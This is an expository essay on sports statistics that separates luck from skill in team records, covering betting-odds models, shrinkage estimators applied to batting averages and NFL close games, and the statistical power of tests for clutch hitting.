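The spread that remains after subtracting luck includes everything other than chance that made some teams win more than others, and some of that isn't skill. Pro Football Reference's *2025 AFC Standings* rate Denver's opponents in 2025 as 1.8 points a game worse than average and Tennessee's as 3.4 points better. When margins have a standard deviation of 13 points, an extra point a game adds roughly half a win over the season for a team near the average. The schedule gave Denver about one extra win and took about one and a half from Tennessee. Denver finished 14-3 and Tennessee 3-14, so the schedule widened the gap between them, and splitting the spread into luck and skill counts that increase as skill.

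Schedules can also narrow the spread. An NFL team plays three games a year against teams that finished in the same position in their own divisions the year before, which gives last year's winners somewhat harder opponents.

*Luck, Skill, and Head-to-Head Competition in Major League Baseball* (Nahinsky, 2020) argues that the introduction of divisions in 1969 explains much of the decline in skill that Palmer measured. For seasons after 1968, Nahinsky used only games within each division and scaled the records up to 162 games. This gave a standard deviation of skill of 11.0 wins for the 1980s, compared with Palmer's 7.8.

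But scaling up a short record also scales up the luck in it. Teams played about 84 games a year within their divisions in the 1980s. Luck in 84 games has a variance of 21, which becomes about 78 when the record is stretched to 162 games. Nahinsky subtracted 40.5, the figure for a real 162-game season, but subtracting 78 brings the standard deviation of skill down to about 9 wins. Divisions may well explain part of the decline, but most of it seems real.

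Nahinsky also found that some teams do unusually well or badly against particular opponents. The 1954 Chicago White Sox won 94 games and went 17-5 against Boston but 7-15 against the Yankees. Over an 18-game series, these matchup effects had a standard deviation of about 1.5 wins, compared with 2.1 for luck. In every decade he tested, they were too large to be chance. They matter when forecasting a particular series but hardly affect the split between skill and luck over a full season, because a team's good and bad matchups, measured against its own average, cancel out.

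Injuries and trades change a team's skill during the season, but the split measures only its average strength over the year. If a team loses its quarterback in the second week, most of the damage appears as low skill, although many people would call it bad luck. The luck part of the split stays about right because changes in a team's chance of winning hardly affect it. For a forecast, though, the team's strength at the end of the season matters more than its average.

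### Using betting odds instead of results

Lopez and colleagues avoid several of these problems by using betting odds instead of wins and losses. Suppose a bettor risks $127 to win $100 on the Chicago Cubs (−127), or $100 to win $117 on the Arizona Diamondbacks (+117). To break even, these bets have to win 55.9 and 46.1 percent of the time. The percentages add up to 102 because the bookmaker takes a cut. Dividing each by 1.02 gives win probabilities of 54.8 percent for the Cubs and 45.2 percent for the Diamondbacks.

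Lopez and colleagues did this for about 55,000 games in the four leagues, mostly from 2006 to 2016. They checked that teams given a certain chance of winning won about that often. They then fitted a model in which the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing) equal the difference between the two teams' strengths plus a home advantage. In the model, strengths can drift from week to week and move toward the average between seasons.

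Odds have two advantages over results. A team that wins on a lucky bounce gets a full win in the standings, but the bounce should barely change its odds for the next game. The model also accounts for each opponent's strength, so an easy schedule doesn't make a team look better.

On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation of team strength was 0.182 in baseball, 0.246 in the NHL, 0.559 in the NFL and 0.660 in the NBA. Converting these figures to a team's chance of beating an average opponent at a neutral site makes them roughly comparable with Palmer's:

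| League | Games in a season | Skill SD from records (Palmer) | K | Luck's share | Skill SD from odds (Lopez and colleagues) | K | Luck's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 82 | 0.148 | 11 | 13% | 0.15 | 11 | 12% |
| NFL | 16 | 0.146 | 12 | 42% | 0.13 | 15 | 48% |
| NHL | 82 | – | – | – | 0.061 | 67 | 45% |
| MLB | 162 | 0.055 | 83 | 34% | 0.045 | 123 | 43% |

The methods agree closely for basketball and less well for baseball. Estimates from records probably overstate skill a little, because they include differences in schedule. Estimates from odds probably understate it, because if a team is better than bettors realize, its extra wins look like luck. The methods also cover slightly different periods. A K of around 100 is a reasonable compromise for baseball.

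In the model, when two randomly chosen teams played at a neutral site, the better team's median chance of winning was 67 percent in the NBA, 64 percent in the NFL, 57 percent in the NHL and 56 percent in baseball. The better team had more than a 75 percent chance in about 27 percent of these NBA games and 20 percent of the NFL games, but in almost no hockey or baseball games. Against an equal opponent, the home team's chance was 62.0 percent in the NBA, 58.9 percent in the NFL, 55.5 percent in the NHL and 54.0 percent in baseball.

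About a quarter of NHL games go to overtime or a shootout. Lopez and colleagues describe these as roughly coin flips, which may be one reason hockey is so close to baseball. For baseball's playoffs to reward the best teams as reliably as the NBA's do, they would need 16 teams and series of about 75 games. The researchers advise executives to look past wins and losses before firing a coach, and warn against judging a baseball or hockey team on its playoff results alone.

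A typical weekly change in strength moved an NFL team's chance of beating an average opponent by nearly four percentage points, but a baseball team's by less than one. By the model's estimates, an NFL team that is well above average in Week 1 should keep about 70 percent of its advantage by Week 17, and 69 percent of what remains over the offseason. Teams should keep 62 percent over the offseason in baseball and the NBA, and 54 percent in the NHL.

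Odds are much less useful for measuring close-game skill. They give a team's chance of winning the whole game, and a team that is good in the last two minutes may have the same odds as one that is good in the first quarter. To measure close-game skill, analysts still have to rely mainly on the results of close games.

### The same game with different players

A league's K depends on its teams as well as its sport. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, illustrate this with chess. Against opponents drawn at random from all players, a player rated 1300 might win 20 percent of games and one rated 2000 might win 95 percent, so knowing who is playing helps a great deal in predicting the result. If the 2000-rated player enters a tournament where everyone has the same rating, knowing who is playing no longer helps, even though the rules of chess are the same.

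Gilbert and Wells estimated how much of the variation in a team's single-game performance comes from fluctuation rather than lasting skill. For the 2015 to 2017 seasons, the averages were about 69 percent in the NFL, 73 percent in the NBA, 87 percent in the NHL and 90 percent in baseball, for which they had only two seasons. This reverses the order of the NFL and the NBA in the odds-based ranking, but the gap between their estimates is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The NFL also plays so few games that the starting assumptions, which gave skill and luck equal weight, probably pulled its estimate down.

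These percentages apply only to games between elite teams. An NFL team would beat a high-school team every time, so "football is 69 percent luck" would be a bad summary.

### When competitors become more equal

Michael Mauboussin's paradox of skill follows from the variance split. As competitors become more equal in skill, the variance from skill falls while the variance from luck hardly changes over the same number of games, so luck's share of the total rises. If every team improved by the same amount, their chances against each other would stay the same, so a higher level of play doesn't raise luck's share by itself.

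In baseball, the standard deviation of team skill was about 13 wins in the first half of the twentieth century and has been about 9 since 1971. As a result, K, the number of games at which skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in records, rose from about 39 to 81, and luck's share of the variance over a 162-game season rose from 19 to 33 percent.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about hitters. No major-league player has batted .400 over a full season since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould argued that this was because players in general had improved, though many fans take it as a sign that hitters have declined. In his account, the worst hitters lost their jobs and the best had less room to stand out, so averages bunched together and extreme ones disappeared.

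Palmer's batting figures fit this fairly well:

| Seasons | League batting average | Total SD | Luck SD | Skill SD | Luck's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–10 | .265 | .037 | .021 | .030 | 32% |
| 1921–30 | .300 | .035 | .021 | .028 | 36% |
| 1941–50 | .273 | .030 | .021 | .022 | 49% |
| 2011–16 | .264 | .030 | .021 | .021 | 49% |

In the 1920s, a .400 average was 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, which a league with over 100 regular hitters could expect to see now and then. In 2011–16 it was 4.5 standard deviations above, which is too rare to expect even once in a century. Nearly all of the narrowing in the spread of averages had happened by the 1940s, so growing equality can't explain much of what has changed since.

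A narrower spread in batting averages also doesn't prove that hitters became more equal, because some give up hits in exchange for home runs. *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play* (2026) splits batting average into how often a hitter makes contact and how often contact becomes a hit. In 2025 hitters who were better at one tended to be worse at the other, which made the variance of batting averages (on a logarithmic scale) 39 percent smaller than if the two were unrelated. Two hitters can therefore have the same average and very different abilities. When Palmer used a measure that also counts walks and power, the spread in skill was about the same in the 1990s as in the 1900s and has narrowed only a little since.

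Luck is also concentrated in one part of a batting average. *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (2026) finds that making contact behaves like a skill, while what happens after contact behaves largely like noise, though hitters differ in how hard they hit the ball. *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play* estimates that luck accounts for 21 percent of the variance in home-run rates and 66 percent of the variance in how often other balls in play become hits.

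A league can become less equal over time. In *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?*, Li and Xu (2026) estimated clubs' abilities from match results in 25 seasons of the English Premier League. They found that the gaps between clubs widened in 2005/06 and have stayed wide since, except in 2010/11. Some of those seasons still had close title races, because two or three clubs can be evenly matched at the top of a very unequal league.

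## Estimating one team's skill from its record

The number K describes a whole league, but it also gives an estimate for any one team. Add K average games to the games the team has played, then take the winning percentage of the total:

estimated skill = (wins + K × class average) / (games + K)

The class average is the winning rate of the team's reference class. With a K of 100 close games and a class average of .500, a team that goes 8-2 has an estimate of (8 + 50) / (10 + 100) = .527. If it reached 40-10 by winning at the same rate, its estimate would be (40 + 50) / (50 + 100) = .600.

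This is equivalent to the earlier regression formula, μ + R × (X − μ), with the reliability R equal to n/(n + K). Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it moves every record toward the average of its class. It moves short records further than long ones.

### Where the added games come from

The added games look like a convenient fiction, but they follow from a standard model, the beta-binomial. Suppose we know a team's class and nothing else about it. Its true winning rate p could take many values, and a beta distribution describes how likely each one is. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

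p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). To match the class, set a to K × class average and b to K × (1 − class average). With a K of 100 and a class average of .56, a is 56 and b is 44, which puts about two-thirds of teams between .51 and .61.

Then the team plays its games. For a given p, the chance of w wins and l losses is proportional to p^w × (1 − p)^l. By Bayes' rule we multiply the two expressions, which gives

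p^(a + w − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + l − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with the wins added to a and the losses added to b. Its mean is (a + w) / (a + b + w + l), which is the shrinkage formula. Belonging to the class therefore counts for exactly as much as 56 earlier wins and 44 earlier losses. (Strictly, K in this model is one less than K from the variance formula, but at 100 that makes no practical difference.)

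The psychologist Truman Kelley used the same idea for test scores. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, takes the formula from Kelley's 1947 textbook. In the notation used here, it is

estimated true score = R × observed score + (1 − R) × group average

Brennan points out the awkward consequence that a person has a different estimate for each group they belong to. Pulling all students toward one average leaves their ranking unchanged, but pulling men toward the men's average and women toward the women's will probably reorder them. Similarly, two teams that both go 11-0 in close games can get different estimates because one was much better in its other games.

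### Why it helps to estimate many performers together

Kelley's formula needs a known reliability. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a version that estimates the amount of shrinkage from the records themselves. For N performers with equally long records, the form that shrinks toward the group's average is

estimate = average + (1 − (N − 3) × σ² / S) × (record − average)

σ² is the variance due to luck in one record, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the records and their average. If the performers are equally skilled, S will be close to Nσ², so the factor in front will be close to zero and every estimate will be close to the average. If their skills differ widely, S will be large and the estimates will stay close to the records.

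To the surprise of other statisticians, James and Stein proved that the estimates have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw records, whatever the performers' true skills are, if luck follows a normal distribution with a known variance and there are at least four performers. The total squared error is the sum of the squared differences between each performer's estimate and true skill.

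The reason is easier to see when the shrinkage is very small. If we move every record 1 percent of the way toward the average, the luck in the records also shrinks by 1 percent, so its squared error falls by about 2 percent. Shrinking the real differences in skill by 1 percent adds a new error, but its square is only one ten-thousandth of the squared differences in skill. A small enough move therefore always helps. The hard part is knowing how far to move the records, but with four or more performers, the spread of their records is a good enough guide.

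One player's hits raise the average, which is evidence about what players of this kind can do, so they also raise the estimate for a player who never bats against him. The theorem holds even for unrelated quantities, but their true values are usually far apart, which makes the gain in accuracy tiny.

The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for an individual can get worse. Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, simulated ten performers, one of whom was far better than the rest. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for the other nine, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04.

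### Eighteen batters after 45 at-bats

Efron and Morris (1975) tried the method on baseball in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after 45 at-bats (official turns at hitting) in 1970 to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme case to count against the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

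| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .261 | .269 |
| Scott | .222 | .256 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

The shrunken estimates kept about 21 percent of each player's distance from the average, which is equivalent to adding about 170 average at-bats to each player's record. On a scale that makes luck equally large for every player, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. The shrunken estimate was more accurate for 15 of the 18 players. On the ordinary batting-average scale, the typical error fell from .065 to .034.

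Most of that gain came from the group's average. The 18 players' combined average after 45 at-bats was .265, and predicting that for every player would have produced a typical error of .037. Knowing how each man had started the season improved the forecasts only slightly.

Shrinkage can change rankings when some records are longer than others. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29 percent above expectation, but its sample was so small that the estimate shrank to 3.5 percent. The city with the second-highest rate had a much larger sample, and its estimate fell only from 21 to 19 percent. Similarly, with a K of 100 and a class average of .500, a team that is 30-15 in close games has an estimate of .552 and ranks above a 6-0 team, whose estimate is .528.

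Eighteen batters is a small sample. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) repeated the test with the 2005 season, using 567 players' averages from the first three months to predict their averages in the last three. The worst method was to predict that each player would repeat his early average. Compared with that method, predicting the overall average for everyone reduced the squared error by 15 percent, and the best shrinkage methods reduced it by about half.

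Two other shrinkage methods were barely more accurate than taking the averages at face value. Both gave more weight to players with many at-bats. These players tend to be better hitters, and their averages were closer together, so the methods underestimated the spread in skill and shrank the averages too much.

The choice of class also mattered. Pitchers hit .153 in the first half and everyone else hit .255. When Brown separated the two groups, no shrinkage method did significantly better than predicting the group's average for every player. Some methods clearly beat that prediction for the non-pitchers, but only with five months of data.

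### A forecast for the 2025 Chiefs

The Chiefs' point difference in 2024 implies a close-game rate of .54, or .57 without the meaningless loss at the end, so .56 is a reasonable class average. For K, 100 and 278 cover a plausible range, since they correspond to standard deviations of .05 and .03 in close-game skill. An 11-0 record then gives

K = 100: (11 + 56) / (11 + 100) = .604

K = 278: (11 + 155.7) / (11 + 278) = .577

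A perfect record in 11 games raises the estimate by only two to four percentage points. The Chiefs won one of their ten close games in 2025.

| Forecast | Expected wins in 10 games | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as in 2024 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Shrinkage, K = 100 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Shrinkage, K = 278 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Class average | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Even split | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The shrinkage forecast was in the right direction and did far better than a forecast of another perfect season. An even split did better still, but so would any lower forecast, so this one season doesn't help us choose between the sensible methods.

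All of the estimates were far too high. At a true win rate of .60, the chance of winning at most one of ten games is about 1 in 600, and at .577 it is about 1 in 370. These chances are calculated as if the estimated rate were exact. Averaging over the whole beta distribution, which allows for the possibility that the Chiefs were weaker than estimated, raises them to about 1 in 440 and 1 in 320.

No reasonable method would have forecast 1-9. A forecast of six wins is an average over many possible seasons, and in almost nine out of ten of them the team wins between four and eight. The result also looks worse for the method than it is, because the Chiefs are a famous example only because their record collapsed. Few people would discuss them if they had gone 5-5. With 32 teams playing every year, a few results this unlikely should turn up over the decades.

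The team had probably changed as well, and not only because Mahomes missed the last three games. Its smaller point difference in 2025 implies a close-game win rate of .52. A team with that rate has about a 1 in 130 chance of winning at most one of ten close games. The decline in point difference accounts for about one of the five missing wins. The other four came from bad luck, including the opposing kickers' nearly perfect season, and from any weakness that doesn't show in the point difference.

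A slightly broader test uses the five teams with the best one-score records of 2024. Predicting .58 for all five in 2025 would have produced about a quarter of the squared error of predicting that each would repeat its 2024 record, or about a fifth without the Chiefs. This test still overstates the benefit of shrinkage, because it includes only teams with extreme records. A proper test would include the whole league, as Brown did for batters.

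New results go into the same formula. If the Chiefs' skill and class average stayed the same, the 1-9 season lowers their estimate from .604 to (12 + 56) / (21 + 100) = .562. Their 3-2 record in the first 12 games of 2026 raises it to .563, almost the same as before the 11-0 season.

### Is shrinkage unfair to exceptional teams?

After 45 at-bats, shrinkage put Clemente's average at .294, well below the .346 he went on to hit. Efron remarks that baseball fans knew how good Clemente was and would not have shrunk his average so drastically. Shrinkage could underestimate a great team in the same way.

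If we knew that a team was exceptional, the complaint would be right. Suppose a team's true close-game rate is .65 and its class average is .56. With a K of 100, its estimate will average only .569 after 11 close games and .605 after 100. Brennan lists this bias among the costs of Kelley's formula.

But a forecaster can't tell which 11-0 teams are exceptional. If the class average and K are right, the shrunken estimate is correct on average across all teams with that record. The raw record would be correct on average if one team replayed its games many times, but it is far too high for teams picked for their great records.

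Shrinkage works badly when a class contains a few performers far outside the usual range. Efron and Morris calculated that, for one such player among their 18, the shrunken estimate's expected squared error could be more than four times that of the raw average. As a compromise, they limit how far an estimate can move from the record. With a limit of one standard deviation of luck, Clemente's estimate is .334 instead of .294, and according to Efron the group as a whole loses only about 10 percent of the benefit of shrinkage.

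The same limit would be a poor choice for close games. The standard deviation of luck over 11 games is about .15, so the Chiefs' estimate after 2024 could not have fallen below .85, and the forecast for 2025 would have been 8.5 wins. A limit that protects the estimates of real outliers also keeps lucky teams' estimates close to their records. That tradeoff is reasonable for hitters, among whom outliers are known to exist, but the season-to-season correlations give little reason to expect many outliers in close games.

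Fairness matters more than accuracy when the estimate decides a reward. It would be unjust to give one student a lower mark than another with the same test score because the first belongs to a weaker group, even if this made the marks more accurate. Shrinkage is for forecasting and for decisions that depend on skill, such as how much to pay a player for the next three seasons.

### Using other evidence to set the class average

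The best way to avoid underestimating an exceptional performer is usually to choose a more suitable comparison group. Clemente had hit extremely well in earlier years, so his 45 at-bats belonged with those of other established stars. Their average would have been well above .265, and shrinking his average toward it would have underestimated his skill by much less.

The class average can also vary continuously with a measurement. Efron describes 157 volunteers whose kidney function tended to decline with age. The one volunteer aged 55 scored −0.01, while the line fitted to all the volunteers gives −1.46 at that age. Shrinking the score toward the line instead of the overall average gives about −0.45. For a football team, the score would be shrunk toward the close-game win rate that its general quality predicts.

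Point difference is one measure of that quality, but play-by-play efficiency is often better. Efficiency measures how much each play improved a team's scoring prospects, given the down, the distance needed and the position on the field. An offense runs roughly a thousand plays in a season, so luck averages out much more than it does over 11 close games.

Suppose an analyst concluded from the Chiefs' lack of long gains in 2024 that they were only two points a game better than their opponents. The class average would then be .52, and the estimate after an 11-0 record, with a K of 100, would be (11 + 52) / 111 = .568 instead of .604. This change would cancel most of what the perfect record had added. The analyst must avoid counting evidence twice, though. If the efficiency figures include the blocked kick against Denver, that play has already raised the class average before the win is counted.

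In *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?*, Birnbaum (2005) used this kind of detail to estimate the talent behind baseball teams' records. He looked for luck in five places: unusually good years by hitters, unusually good years by pitchers, the timing of the team's hits, the timing of its opponents' hits, and the gap between its wins and its runs. The 1993 Philadelphia Phillies won 97 games and lost 65. By his count, they gained 131 runs from hitters' lucky years, 39 from pitchers' lucky years and 24 from the timing of their own hits, and lost a total of 32 in the other two categories. The net gain of 162 runs is worth about 16 wins, at ten runs per win, and without those wins the Phillies would have had an average record.

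With a K of 100 games, shrinking their record alone would put the Phillies at about 91 wins. The extra evidence lowers this by another ten, which fits with their finishing last in their division the year before and second-last the year after. But Birnbaum judged each player partly by the two following seasons, which a forecaster couldn't have done at the time. He also acknowledges that his method may overstate luck, because it doesn't separate luck from real changes. It counts Steve Blass's sudden inability to throw strikes in 1973 as bad luck, and Norm Cash's 1961 season with an illegal bat as good luck. For a typical team, the two approaches agree well. An earlier theoretical study of his found that teams with 109 wins have the talent for 98 on average, and adding 100 average games to a 109-win season also gives 98.

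The Chiefs' 2026 season shows how differently the two kinds of evidence should count. With a K of 100, one more close win moves an estimate of .560 only to .564. Yet after the Chiefs beat Indianapolis by three points in overtime that September, Arrowhead Addict's *Chiefs' latest one-score win feels nothing like the lucky wins* (2026) argued that the win was no fluke because the team had driven down the field for the deciding kick.

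The defense is better evidence. According to KC Kingdom's *Chiefs gritty Thursday night win made history* (2026), the Chiefs were allowing a league-best 15.5 points a game by early December, down from 19.3 in 2025. If they scored at their 2025 rate, they would be outscoring opponents by about six points a game, which would raise the class average from .52 to about .57. The roster had also changed, with the additions of receiver Josh Downs and kicker Justin Tucker, so the close games of 2024 and 2025 should count for less.

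## Whether a real close-game skill could go undetected

The main evidence against close-game skill is that teams with a surplus of close wins rarely have another the next year. But the correlation between close-game records in consecutive seasons would also be near zero if the skill were real and the records were too noisy to show it. An NFL team plays about eight close games a season, and over eight games luck typically moves a winning percentage by 18 percentage points. So before treating a low correlation as evidence of luck, we need to know how likely the comparison was to detect a real skill.

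### James changes his mind

Baseball analysts argued about this question for years, mostly over clutch hitting, the supposed ability to hit better than usual at important moments. In 1977 Dick Cramer found that the clutch hitters of 1969 were not clutch hitters again in 1970, and concluded that their timely hits had been luck. Bill James accepted this and used the same method to test many other supposed skills.

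In *Underestimating the Fog*, James (2004) listed conclusions that he thought analysts had reached too confidently, including the claim that winning close games is luck. He now thought it was "probably not all luck", though he offered no new evidence.

James changed his view because of a mistake he had made about platoon differentials. Right-handed batters generally hit better against left-handed pitchers, and a batter's platoon differential is the gap between his averages against left-handed and right-handed pitchers. In 1988 James found that players with large differentials one year had ordinary ones the next, and he concluded that the differences between individual batters were just luck. He later realized that many batters do have lasting differences in their differentials, which his method had missed.

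James blamed the measurement. A batter who hits .340 against left-handers and .290 against right-handers has a differential of .050, which combines the luck in both averages. With 150 at-bats against left-handers and 450 against right-handers, luck typically moves the differential by about 42 points of batting average (.042), while a normal differential is only 25 to 30 points. Comparing one year's differential with the next combines the luck in four averages.

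He concluded that "random data proves nothing", because a study that fails completely also produces random data. The article's title comes from its image of a sentry who looks into thick fog, sees no army and reports that none is there.

### How much luck is in a difference

James wrote that if two statistics are each 30 percent luck, the difference between them can be as much as 60 percent luck. According to Dan Agonistes' *The Fog is Lifting* (2005), the statistician Jim Albert called the idea that luck adds up this way "nonsense".

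Both had a point. Suppose luck makes up a share L of the variance in each statistic, the two statistics have equal variances, and the skills behind them have a correlation of ρ. Luck's share of the variance in the difference is then

L / (L + (1 − L) × (1 − ρ))

If L is 0.3 and the skills are unrelated, luck still accounts for 30 percent of the variation in the difference between the two records. If the skills have a correlation of 0.9, luck's share rises to 81 percent, because subtraction removes most of the skill and none of the luck. Hitting left-handers and hitting right-handers are very similar skills, as are winning close games and winning other games. James's 60 percent was therefore wrong as a general limit, but if anything he understated the role of luck in the cases he cared about.

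### Testing the test

In *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test*, first published in 2005, Birnbaum (2008) replied that random data can be good evidence against an effect if the study would probably have found one. Birnbaum set out to measure the statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists) of the year-to-year test of clutch hitting.

He took 137 players from 1974 and 1975 and compared each one's batting average in the late innings of close games with his average the rest of the time. The correlation between the two seasons' differences was 0.016. Thirteen more pairs of seasons, up to 1989 and 1990, produced no significant positive correlation either. He then kept the players' at-bats but simulated their hits, using clutch skills he had chosen, and ran the same test on the simulated seasons.

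| Standard deviation of clutch skill, in batting average | Simulated single-season tests that detected it | Tests of 14 seasons combined |
|---|---|---|
| .030 | 11 of 14 | – |
| .020 | 12 of 28 | – |
| .015 | 11 of 56 | almost all |
| .010 | 5 of 56 | 3 of 19 |

The real seasons, combined into 2,057 comparisons, showed nothing unusual. The test would almost certainly have detected a spread of .015, so Birnbaum concluded that the true spread is smaller than that and probably below .010. He agreed that the test could not detect a spread of .0075.

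James (2008) responded in *Mapping the Fog* with an imaginary league of 100 batters. Eighty hit equally well in all situations. The other 20 hit up to 50 points better or worse in the clutch, and each player's difference stayed the same from year to year. James counted a player as consistent if he was better in the clutch in both seasons or worse in both. On average, only 52.4 percent of players would be consistent. There was a 35 percent chance that 50 or fewer would be, in which case the skill would seem not to exist.

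But James's count ignored the size of each difference, so a player who was one point better in both years counted as much as one who was 50 points better in both. In Birnbaum (2008), *Response to “Mapping the Fog”*, a regression on James's imaginary league detected the skill in 11 of 56 simulated seasons. Luck alone would be expected to produce one or two such results. A regression on one season would still usually miss the skill, but one on 14 seasons together would probably detect it.

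James also objected to Birnbaum treating repeated failures to find an effect as evidence that there was none. Stan Musial was a superb hitter in 1948, but if someone split his season into 61 pieces of ten at-bats each, no piece would prove that he was above average. By Birnbaum's logic, James argued, those 61 failures would show that Musial was ordinary. Combining the pieces solves this problem, because Musial's quality is obvious over the whole season. Birnbaum had already combined his 14 seasons of data into one regression and still found no effect.

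Their positions were closer than they seemed. Neither claimed to know whether clutch hitting exists, and James agreed that a spread of .030 was impossible, since batting averages themselves vary by only about .028 among regular players. His warning applies to any study whose power nobody has checked. Once the power is known, results that look random rule out the effects that the study would have detected.

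### What 865 pairs of NFL seasons can rule out

Chase Stuart, writing at Football Perspective, found a correlation of 0.04 between NFL teams' surplus close wins in successive seasons. With about 865 pairs of seasons, its standard error is about 0.034 (1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs). The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, therefore runs from about −0.03 to 0.11.

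If each team's skill stays the same, the correlation between seasons, r, equals the reliability, and we can work backward to the variance of skill:

Var(S) = Var(L) × r / (1 − r)

The variance in win rate due to luck over eight close games is 0.25/8 = 0.031. At the upper end of the interval, the standard deviation of skill is then about 0.06. A team one standard deviation above average would win about half a game more per season than its general quality predicts.

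| True correlation | Standard deviation of close-game skill | Extra wins in eight close games | Chance of detection with 865 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.6 | over 99% |

A skill counts as detected here if the measured correlation is above 0.056, which luck alone would produce 5 percent of the time. A true correlation of 0.05 would go undetected more often than not. Many researchers use a stricter two-sided test, which also checks for unusually negative correlations. That test would detect a true correlation of 0.05 about 31 percent of the time.

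James's point about differences applies here too, because Stuart subtracted an expected record that was itself affected by luck in the team's other games. But he had already pulled that expected record toward .500, so its luck adds less than a fifth to the variance due to luck. Allowing for this extra variance raises the upper limit on the standard deviation from 0.06 to nearly 0.07.

These figures rule out a league in which half the teams win 60 percent of their close games and the other half win 40 percent, because the correlation would then be about 0.25 with eight close games a season. They don't rule out a league in which 5 percent of teams win 65 percent of their close games and everyone else wins half. The correlation there would be about 0.03, almost what Stuart found, and his data would have had only a one in four chance of detecting it. We can't tell from these data whether the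 NFL has one or two such teams in any season or none.

Waiting for more seasons won't help much. An analyst would need about 2,500 pairs, or 77 years of a 32-team league, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.05.

Baseball data limit the possible skill per game more tightly, because a team plays many more close games. The best estimate of persistence from Bill James's study of one-run games was about 4 percent, give or take 3, so 10 percent is a reasonable upper limit. Over 48 one-run games, 10 percent corresponds to a standard deviation in skill of about 0.024, less than half the football figure. A skill advantage of that size would still be worth a little more than one win a season.

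### When the team itself changes

All of these limits assume that skill lasts. If a team wins close games because of its kicker and then loses him, the next season is a poor test of whether it had the skill.

If close-game skill fades about as fast as general strength does in the estimates of Lopez and colleagues, its correlation from one season to the next is roughly 0.6. The upper limit of 0.11 on the correlation between records then allows a reliability of up to about 0.18 within a season. At that reliability, close-game skill would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, or two-thirds of a win.

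So a team could have had more close-game skill in a particular year than the year-to-year correlation suggests. This matters when judging whether the team deserved credit, but it helps little in forecasting, because a team whose skill depended on its kicker loses that skill if he leaves before the next season. Even with a correlation of 0.11 between records, a team that finishes four close wins above expectation would be predicted to finish only 0.4 of a win above it the next year.

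### Clutch hitting after fifty years

Analysts of clutch hitting eventually collected enough data to look for very small effects, but *Do Clutch Hitters Exist?* (Cramer, 1977) covered only two seasons. It measured how much each plate appearance changed the team's chance of winning, then subtracted what the player's overall hitting would predict. A player with a positive remainder had hit at good moments. By this measure, Carl Yastrzemski, famous for his hitting in the 1967 pennant race, was the most consistently untimely hitter in the majors in 1969 and 1970.

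Cramer reported "not even a hint" of a correlation between the two seasons, but his r-squared values, .038 for 60 National League players and .055 for 62 American League players, correspond to correlations of about 0.19 and 0.23. Those are far larger than any in the NFL data, though he didn't say whether they were positive or negative. If both were positive, luck alone would produce results that strong only about 2 percent of the time, and his study, which started the case against clutch hitting, would have been evidence that the skill exists. The correlations were probably noise, since later studies with far more data found much smaller ones.

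Andrew Dolphin produced the first strong evidence of a real clutch-hitting effect in 2004. Dan Agonistes' *Clutch Hitting Fact or Fiction* (2004) quotes his main result. An average hitter reaches base in 49 of about 150 clutch plate appearances a season, and luck typically changes his times on base by 5.7. A hitter one standard deviation above average in clutch ability reaches base 1.1 more times, compared with 3.9 more for a hitter one standard deviation above average in general ability.

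In the discussion at TangoTiger (2004), *Clutch Hitting*, Dolphin wrote that only 0.4 percent of his simulations without clutch skill differed as much from chance as the real data did. He put the standard deviation of clutch skill at .007 in on-base average (the share of plate appearances in which a hitter reaches base) and calculated that this would produce a correlation of 0.04 between seasons. The NFL figure for close games is the same. A real skill can therefore produce a correlation that small, although luck can produce one just as easily in a sample as small as the NFL's.

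*The Book* (2006), by Tom Tango, Mitchel Lichtman and Andrew Dolphin, similarly estimates that about one player in six improves his on-base average by at least eight points (.008) under pressure, and that about as many get worse by that much.

The effect may have little to do with nerve. Dolphin found that singles hitters tended to improve in the clutch and power hitters to decline, and that hitting style accounted for about half of the variance in clutch skill. Some readers suggested that power hitters try for a home run in a close game and accept a higher risk of an out, which would make their decline a result of tactics. Others thought that the better pitchers used late in games give power hitters more trouble, but Dolphin found that pitching in clutch situations was nearly the same as at other times, apart from 6 percent more strikeouts.

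Studies that concluded against clutch hitting are mostly consistent with an effect this small:

| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grabiner, in Baseball Prospectus | past and current clutch hitting | 0.01 |
| Birnbaum | 14 pairs of seasons | 0.02 on average |
| Cramer and Palmer | consecutive seasons over 50 years | about 0.045, sign not given |
| Baseball Player Won-Loss Records | odd and even plays within a season | 0.045 |

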